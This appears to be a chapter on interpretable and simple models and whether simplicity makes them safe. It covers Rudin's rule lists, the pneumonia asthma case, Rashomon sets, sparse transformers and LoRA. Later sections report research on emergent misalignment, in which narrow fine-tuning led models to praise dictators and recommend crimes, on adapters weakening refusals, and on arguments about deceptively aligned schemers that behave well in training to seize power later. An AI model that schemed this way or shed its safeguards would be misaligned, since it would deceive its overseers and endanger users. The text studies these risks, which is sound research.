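The model with the lowest force error was the only one to fail. Its simulation heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, even though the model had passed the energy conservation tests. Fine-tuning had damaged parts of the energy surface that the new data did not cover. This result comes from a single series of models, but it shows that the model with the lowest test error can be the least reliable.

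Test error is an average over atomic arrangements collected in advance. In a simulation, each predicted force helps determine the next arrangement, so a small bias can recur over thousands of steps or move the atoms into arrangements that the test set does not cover. A low test error is therefore good evidence that single predictions are accurate on similar data, but weak evidence that a long simulation will be.

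Researchers learn more by running the simulation and checking quantities whose correct values they know, such as the temperature of each element. They need to check more than one. In a trapped simulation that Ananth and Yue built as an illustration, the heat capacity was correct to within about 1%, but the mean-square displacement of the atoms was only a quarter of its correct value.

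## Models restricted so that people can read them

A hospital cannot test a mortality model by following its advice and recording how many patients die, the way physicists can test a learned potential by running a simulation. But if the designers allow only models that people can read, doctors can check the model against their medical knowledge before anyone uses it.

### Rules, trees and points

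*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that readability is a constraint on a model's form, and that the right constraint depends on the field. For tables of meaningful inputs, the constraint is usually sparsity, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by searching for the lowest value of

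training error + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A short decision tree is similar, but consists of a few yes-or-no questions in an order that depends on the answers. A scoring system gives each finding a whole number of points and adds them up, as many hand-made medical scores do.

Some of these classes are small enough for a useful bound. With 46 inputs, there are about four trillion ways to pick at most five and give each a whole number of points from −10 to 10. The finite-class formula then gives a complexity term of about 0.04 for 10,000 examples, even allowing for the choice of alarm threshold.

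### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … .

Here p is the estimated probability of death, b is a baseline and each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Because the curves can bend, an additive model can treat both low and high temperatures as dangerous. It cannot represent interactions, such as a drug that harms only older patients, unless the designers add a term for that pair of inputs.

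*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It has 46 terms for single inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. People can view the pair terms as coloured maps. The table shows a prediction for an 86-year-old with a very high fever and a history of asthma. The asthma score is invented, the other scores are rounded from the published model, and all remaining terms are set to zero.

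| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a 10% risk) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| History of asthma | −0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 |

A total of −1.15 corresponds to a 24% risk of death. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can delete it, which raises the estimate to 30%, or change it to +0.30, which raises it to 37%. Neither edit changes any other term. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average score.

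A class of models can be readable without being small, so readability and a tighter generalization bound are separate benefits. With enough bends, a curve for age alone could fit any set of outcomes for patients whose ages all differ, so additive models have infinite VC dimension unless the designers also limit the curves.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC (the ranking measure used for the credit models) of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

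Another team member's method learned readable rules from the same data. It was less accurate, but one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

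The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. The networks might, for example, have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy, because anyone could see and change its weight on asthma.

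Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients. Their additive model again learned that asthma lowers the risk. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that had been missed in the original project. They suspected the same cause. The curve for heart rate led them to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had treated these as normal and entered zero.

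The additive class included the dangerous function, and training selected it. Readability differs from inherently safe design because it depends on someone inspecting the model and recognising the problem. A monotonic constraint on asthma would have prevented the error without an inspection, but only if somebody had thought of asthma in advance. Reading the model can reveal hazards that nobody anticipated.

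### Why test accuracy did not reveal the hazard

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, and 25% would die at home. On the test records, an estimate of 5% then has an expected squared loss of 0.0475, while an estimate of 25% has 0.0875, so the 5% estimate would score better. But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the 25% figure, and relying on the 5% estimate would be dangerous. A larger test set would only make the 5% estimate's better score more certain.

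In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the same model could suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under current care. The model is wrong only for decisions that would change that care.

Doctors who edit the model have to estimate the correct curve for asthma from other evidence, because few asthma patients in the records went without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing an input and retraining can change the other curves. Their pneumonia model shows a jump in risk at about age 67, which could reflect retirement, a change of insurance or overfitting, and readers cannot tell which from the curve alone.

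The model also has to be short enough to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with over 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest that doctors look at the terms that matter most for each patient. That can explain a single prediction, but a dangerous term could go unnoticed until a patient it affects arrives.

### Rudin's argument

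Many developers keep a complex model and add a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions this is a poor substitute for a model people can read. If the simpler model matched the complex one in every case, developers could use it alone, so they need both only when the explanation is sometimes wrong. The explanation may also use different inputs from the complex model. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the arrest data, so an explanation could attribute a prediction to race when the complex model uses only age and criminal history.

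Complexity also creates practical problems. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of rearrest, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff make a mistake on 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know to allow for this.

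Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful. The three-rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. This is weak evidence about complex learned models, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and its formula is secret rather than especially complicated. Credit scoring offers a better comparison. In a 2018 competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, readable models performed just as well, and an additive model won a prize. The hospital data point the same way:

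| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many simple models into one that is hard to read. The additive model with pairs outperformed both on the pneumonia task and nearly matched the better of the two on the readmission task.

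The examples above all use data in tables. A single pixel in a photograph means little, so a rule that used only five pixels would be useless. For photographs, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. However, they also learn how to measure the similarity between two parts, and people cannot read that step.

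Readable models can also be hard to find, as with the rules made of three patterns. Rudin replies that the worst case is often avoidable. For example, CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Building readable models still takes skilled labour, which Rudin considers less costly than a flawed model in high-stakes uses. Rudin has no technical answer to the commercial objection that nobody can charge for each use of three published rules. Instead, Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making sellers report how well readable models perform.

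### Rashomon sets

For many datasets, very different models are almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class H whose training error is within θ of the lowest:

{h in H : R̂(h) ≤ min R̂ + θ}.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of a model class that belongs to its Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use it to study when a simple model will be about as accurate as the best complex one. They consider a large class and a smaller one inside it, and define the Rashomon set by statistical risk instead of training error. If the smaller class contains even one model from the large class's Rashomon set, designers can search only the smaller class and lose little accuracy.

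Whether a set of simple models contains a nearly optimal one depends on what share of the larger class is nearly optimal. Suppose the larger class has 100,000 models and the simple ones are a random sample of them. If 1% of the larger class is nearly optimal, 526 simple models are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that at least one of them is nearly optimal. If only 0.1% is nearly optimal, the same guarantee requires 5,156.

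Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample. They therefore also prove that a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models, assuming that every model in the set has a simple model close to it and that the loss changes smoothly between neighbours. But these assumptions can imply that an accurate simple model exists even when the set is small, because a simple model close enough to the best complex one is nearly as accurate.

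Nobody can measure the Rashomon set for statistical risk directly, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign that it is large. In their experiments on 38 classification datasets, different learning algorithms tended to perform similarly when the Rashomon ratio was large. A team that gets nearly the same accuracy from several standard methods therefore has some reason to look for a readable model.

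Noise helps explain why this happens so often with data about people. Suppose two models have error rates of 5% and 10%, and then 30% of the labels flip at random. The error rates become 32% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two, and more models come within any fixed distance of the best error rate. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise also makes complex models overfit, so analysts who check their models on held-out data choose simpler classes. A larger share of the models in those classes is nearly optimal, a pattern they observed in 19 datasets.

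The accuracy lost by requiring readability is an approximation error whose size depends on the problem. It is often small when outcomes are noisy and the inputs are meaningful, but can be large elsewhere, even on tabular data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared many models on California house prices. The 16 whose error was within 15% of the lowest were all boosted models. On a wine-quality dataset, only boosted models and large collections of trees came that close.

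A large Rashomon set also lets designers choose a safer model with little loss of accuracy. If 5% of pneumonia patients had asthma, correcting their estimated risk from 5% to 25% would raise the average squared loss by 0.002. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a loss of about 0.097, so the corrected model would still be close to the best. The uncorrected model could lead to deaths because it underestimates the risk for patients with asthma.

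### Weight-sparse transformers

Language models have no short list of meaningful inputs, so making one readable requires a different restriction. In work at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections inside transformers by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron could interact with only a few others.

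The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of internal parts, that could still do the task when every other part was held at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

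Researchers also found a failure by reading a circuit. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable systems. They picked three simple-looking circuits to study by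 hand and spent about a day on each.

The restriction does not give a useful classical bound either. Storing ten million nonzero 32-bit weights and their positions among ten billion weights takes about 430 million bits, so the finite-class term would fall below 1 only with about 150 million independent examples.

Later work has examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists tens of millions of nonzero weights as the point where readability becomes hard to preserve. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate a large one only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. Their first tests, on small models, changed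 the larger model's choice of punctuation as intended.

### Safety decisions from a list of concepts

Designers can also leave the main model unrestricted and limit only the part that decides whether an action is safe. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, do this for models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. They make a list of M concepts, such as "gasoline", "knife" and "bowl", and find a direction in the model's internal state for each. A language model rates how harmful each concept is. While the robot operates, the system estimates the strength zᵢ of each concept and computes

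s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the harm rating. If s exceeds a threshold, the system weakens the most harmful concepts before the robot acts. On a set of dangerous household instructions, this reduced the share that one robot model carried out from 84.7% to 7.8%. Its success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%.

Wen and colleagues also give a bound on the risk of the safety decision:

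risk ≤ ideal risk + Lε + O(√(M/n)).

Here ε is the average error in the estimated concept strengths, L limits how sharply the right decision can change with them, and n is the number of samples used to build the list. The bound depends on the number of concepts, M, rather than on the thousands of dimensions in the model's internal state. With 128 concepts and 40 sentences for each, √(M/n) is about 0.16, before multiplying by an unstated constant. But a language model wrote those sentences, each about a single concept, so they are not a random sample of the instructions that robots will receive.

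The proof assumes that the right safety decision depends only on the listed concepts. The bound has no term for a hazard missing from the list, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fail to detect it. The choice of list seemed to matter in their transfer test, where another model carried out 73.4% of the dangerous instructions without protection, 27.6% with a list built for a different set of household tasks, and 10.9% with a list built for the tasks being tested.

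Even a complete list of concepts may not be enough, because the score is additive. Suppose gasoline on a stove and a knife near a child are dangerous, while gasoline beside a knife and a child near a cold stove are acceptable. If each concept always adds the same amount, the two dangerous scenes have the same combined score as the two acceptable ones, since both pairs contain the same four concepts. No threshold can then separate the dangerous scenes from the acceptable ones.

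## Whether a simple model is a safe one

The largest language models are too big for anyone to read in full, so it would help if simplicity alone made a model's behaviour acceptable. Developers often adapt a language model to a new task by training very few parameters, which is close to a test of whether it does.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a general-purpose model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a limited change to some of the weight matrices. Leaving out a fixed scaling factor, the new matrix is

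W′ = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows but only r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, the adapter measures a single feature of the layer's input and adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by the feature's value.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072 trainable parameters, about 0.8% as many, and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192. Whatever the training data, the rank of the change to the matrix cannot exceed the rank of the adapter.

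### What adapters preserve and what they cost

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on the open model Llama-2-7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best adapter, of rank 256, solved 22.4%. But the adapter kept more of the model's other abilities, averaging 61.7% on three tests of common sense and general knowledge, compared with 54.5% after full fine-tuning.

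The trade-off depended on the task. With a smaller dataset of programming questions and answers, rank-256 adapters matched full fine-tuning, while rank-16 adapters fell well short. In mathematics, rank-256 adapters forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning did. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters usually forget less even when both methods learn the new task equally well. A later review, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), reports that adapters also change the model's word probabilities less, and mostly at points such as the start of a sentence.

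Forgetting less could help or harm safety, depending on what the model already does. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes using adapters to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, because full fine-tuning tends to damage its reasoning. But *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) cites several studies in which training an adapter for some other task weakened a model's existing safeguards. An adapter restricts the form of the change to a model, but a change of that form can be enough to make the model comply with requests it used to refuse.

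### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains far fewer parameters than a rank-1 update. The method takes the main directions of each weight matrix in the base model, mixes them using fixed random matrices, and trains only a few numbers that set the strength of each mixture. All the layers can share these numbers, much as a convolutional network uses the same filter at every position in an image.

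Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 school maths problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct final answer, raised its accuracy on new problems from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters and to 95% when they trained 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% and 84% respectively. The researchers suggest that a supervised model has to learn every detail of the solutions it imitates, whereas a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it relevant.

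On a wider set of maths tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

The adapter is 26 bytes, so the class contains 2^208 models. With 7,500 examples, the complexity term is about 0.10, compared with about 2,400 for the full model at the same precision. The 0.10 figure gives a valid bound only if the base model did not depend on the training problems, but Morris and colleagues mention signs that Qwen models saw similar problems in their original training.

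Thirteen numbers cannot hold a method for solving maths problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge and that training only changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Two of their other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to full fine-tuning, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. They tested only mathematics, but if the explanation is right, a tiny adapter should also bring out other things the base model contains.

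### Broad harm from a rank-1 adapter

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of their answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

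Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then showed that a rank-1 adapter is enough to misalign a model. They used narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. At regular points in training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began. A rank-1 adapter on a square matrix of this model's width has 10,240 parameters, less than a millionth of the model's total.

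Rao and colleagues also found that such results can depend on superficial features of the data. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model and make it resistant to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, this resistance largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how the effect changes with rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure code and used another language model to judge its answers to the eight questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

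| Rank of adapter | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning gave a rate of 0.3%, and other random seeds gave similarly low rates. On this task, the smallest class produced the most broad harm, while the model learned the narrow behaviour in its training data best at the highest rank.

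The pattern does not hold everywhere. In the versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank. Training on bad medical advice produced about 22% in the largest model even under full fine-tuning, so allowing a larger class of changes does not prevent misalignment either. These results come from one family of models, but they refute the general claim that smaller changes to a model are safer.

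### Simplicity relative to the base model

A model that gives reckless advice about everything can be simpler than one that gives reckless advice only about medicine, depending on the base model. Suppose the base model has already learned a reckless character from its training text, and 30 bits are enough to describe a change that strengthens this character. Limiting the change to medical questions would require also specifying when to apply it, which might take another 20 bits.

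Both changes fit the training data equally well because every training example is about medicine. If each extra bit halves a function's weight, as in the description-length bounds, the broad change has about a million times the weight of the narrow one. The bit counts are invented, but the point does not depend on them. A preference for simplicity favours whatever is easy to reach from the base model, including any harmful behaviour already there.

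Several experiments support this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise work by Soligo and colleagues showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. They also looked for a narrower solution themselves by trying different learning rate schedules when training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fitted the data as well and was clearly less misaligned on other questions.

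Nadaf found evidence of the reckless character before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Differences in the model's internal activity therefore reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four topics, Nadaf summarised these differences as a small set of directions, called a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

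Low-rank training seems to use directions of this kind. Drake and Eberstadt found that adapters trained on insecure code changed the weights along a misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens an existing character that happens to write it. Bad medical advice may be close enough to that character that even full fine-tuning on such advice strengthens it.

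*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that explanations based on personas treat language models too much like people. It proposes instead that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which depends on how the training data relate to what the base model already represents. Under either explanation, nobody can tell from the number of trained parameters whether the resulting behaviour will be acceptable.

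### Whether simplicity favours deceptive goals

The models in these experiments gave harmful answers openly. A long-running theoretical dispute concerns models that would behave well in training and cause harm later. The idea took its modern form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which discusses training processes that produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The paper calls this mesa-optimisation because, as Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the optimisation happens one level below the training process. Such a model might have an objective its designers did not want and perform well in training only to be selected, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

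Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that a strong preference for short programs might favour misaligned models. Some very short programs are powerful optimisers if they can run for long enough, and the shortest program that solves a hard enough task is probably one of them. Being selected would help many of these optimisers pursue their objectives, so they would do well in training whatever those objectives were. People would endorse few simple objectives. The shortest program that solves the task is therefore unlikely to be aligned.

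The argument assumes that computation is almost unlimited and that short programs for hard tasks are optimisers with objectives of their own. Both premises are open to doubt, and Hubinger notes that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

### The smallest circuit for a task

A deceptive program has to do extra computation to check whether it is still in training, so a preference for fast programs might remove deception. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked about the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so a small one can do only a little computation, whereas a short program may run for a very long time.

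Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit could not be deceptive. If part of a circuit works out whether to solve the problem honestly, and the answer in training is always yes, a smaller circuit could leave that part out and just solve the problem. Without that part, the circuit could not decide against honesty later. Christiano could not prove this, partly because the reasoning about whether to be honest might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient method could separate them.

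Hubinger argued that the conjecture is probably false. Suppose that for some collection of tasks, such as learning to classify images from different sets of examples, the smallest circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it. Suppose also that on one of those tasks the search finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger merges the collection into a single task. The smallest circuit for the merged task is the same searching circuit, so it behaves deceptively whenever it meets that task. Minimizing the circuit's size doesn't prevent this, because the policies it searches for need not be small.

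One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no properties of search or deception. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, the smallest circuit for a single task can also be deceptive. It remains an open question whether any such collection exists. Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search, because it could contain good policies from the start. Hubinger replied that with enough different tasks, storing all the answers would take more gates than a general learning method. The commenter accepted this but still expected the best circuit to rely on direct rules of thumb.

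The result is therefore a reason not to treat a small circuit as a guarantee of safety, though it does not show that any particular small circuit is deceptive. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's later views, claims that deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones but slower, and that limiting computation would probably make models uncompetitive. It describes these claims as somewhat speculative.

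### Counting possible goals

In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined related arguments about schemers, which are models that behave well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. According to the counting argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer only make the possibility worth taking seriously.

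A second argument, from simplicity, is that a schemer can have almost any goal, so training can give it a very simple one. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith warns that such discussions are often vague about what "simplicity" means.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that fits those 992 gets most of the others wrong. Counting functions gives the wrong prediction because training does not pick among them at random. They also argue that a network's goals are only a way of describing its behaviour, so there is no separate place in the network where training could insert an arbitrary goal.

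Belrose and Pope dispute the simplicity argument. They say that if "simple" means having a short description in a language suited to neural networks, it just means "likely to be selected", and nobody can tell by intuition which goals are simple. They add that networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

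In the comments, Hubinger replied that the counting should be over settings of the weights. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complex ones, which explains why networks generalise, as in Madhow and Wang's analysis of random weight settings. Arguing for scheming would then require showing that schemers take up a larger share of the settings than aligned models do, and nobody has measured those shares. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 restatement, makes explicit that the count matters only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

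Belrose and Pope's reply defeats the inference from the number of functions alone, but it gives much less support to a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. Overfitting causes errors on held-out data, so there is abundant evidence that networks usually do not overfit. That evidence does not count against scheming, because a capable schemer would also answer held-out questions correctly.

Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed this, because going right then earned a lower reward. Moving the coin would not lower a schemer's reward, because a schemer would collect it wherever it was.

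### A small class and a class that excludes the harm

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a very small class contained a very harmful model. Nadaf added activity along the reckless directions to the untouched Qwen model while it answered questions. As the added activity grew stronger, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

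Suppose a designer lets training choose only this strength, stored as a 16-bit number. The class then has 65,536 models, and with 10,000 examples the complexity term is 0.027. If the examples are all bad medical advice, the bound can guarantee that the selected model will imitate such advice well on new medical questions, but it doesn't limit the harm the model does elsewhere.

Nadaf also tried to exclude the harm while training on bad advice. The table shows what happened when Nadaf removed the same reckless directions from two places.

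| Restriction during training | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from the model's internal activity | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove the directions from the weight updates | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Removing random directions from the internal activity left the rate at 27.5%. The second restriction also limited how training could change the model, but the model could still learn to produce the harmful activity through other weight changes. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so each can be compared only with its own control.

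The successful restriction also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. That is welcome here, but it is unclear whether the method removes only misalignment or also the ability to portray a bad character, which a novelist might want. Nadaf's scoring cannot separate the two because it measures the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale.

A preference with the same aim can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model's activity away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. They think training compensated for the push by strengthening the direction. Training cannot compensate this way if the direction is absent from the activity altogether.

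Removing a subspace is a weaker safeguard than building in a monotonic relation, which can be proved to hold for every input. When Nadaf removed the reckless directions from a model that had already learned the bad behaviour, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may have affected the model's answers through directions nobody had identified.

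## Inputs that the training data do not cover

A hard restriction holds even for inputs unlike any in the training data, where a generalisation bound no longer applies. But if the restriction is wrong for those inputs, the training data cannot correct it.

### Two rules that fit the same records

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for dangerous body temperatures, and two rules fit its records perfectly. Both sound the alarm above 39°C and stay silent between 36°C and 39°C. Below 36°C, rule A stays silent and rule B sounds the alarm. The records contain no patients that cold, and the hospital cannot tell the rules apart by collecting more records from the same source.

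With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the complexity term for a class containing both rules is 0.0136. Removing either rule lowers it to 0.0122. Designers could remove rule B by requiring that a rise in temperature never turns the alarm off, or rule A by requiring the alarm to treat equal distances above and below 37.5°C alike. Both requirements improve the bound equally, but only the symmetry requirement protects cold patients.

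Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where there are no training data, the learned function depends entirely on the bias built into the class, and that this bias could itself be a safety hazard. This dependence also undermines the common safeguard of referring a case to a person only when it lies close to the boundary between two answers. Rule A has one boundary, at 39°C, so a patient at 30°C looks like a very clear case. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of inputs, however far it lies from the boundary.

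### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many functions with about the same expected loss on the training distribution. The data do not favour any one of these functions, so the choice among them can depend on the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, the records favoured the dangerous rule about asthma.

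A small class can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of epidemics with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the data. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and only 1.5% in the second. Early case counts cannot identify the true function even though the class contains it. Epidemiologists need outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

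D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large networks by training 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same starting point. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Deviation | BiT | Deviation |
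|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but the ResNets' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease performed similarly on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their results varied more on a type absent from the training data.

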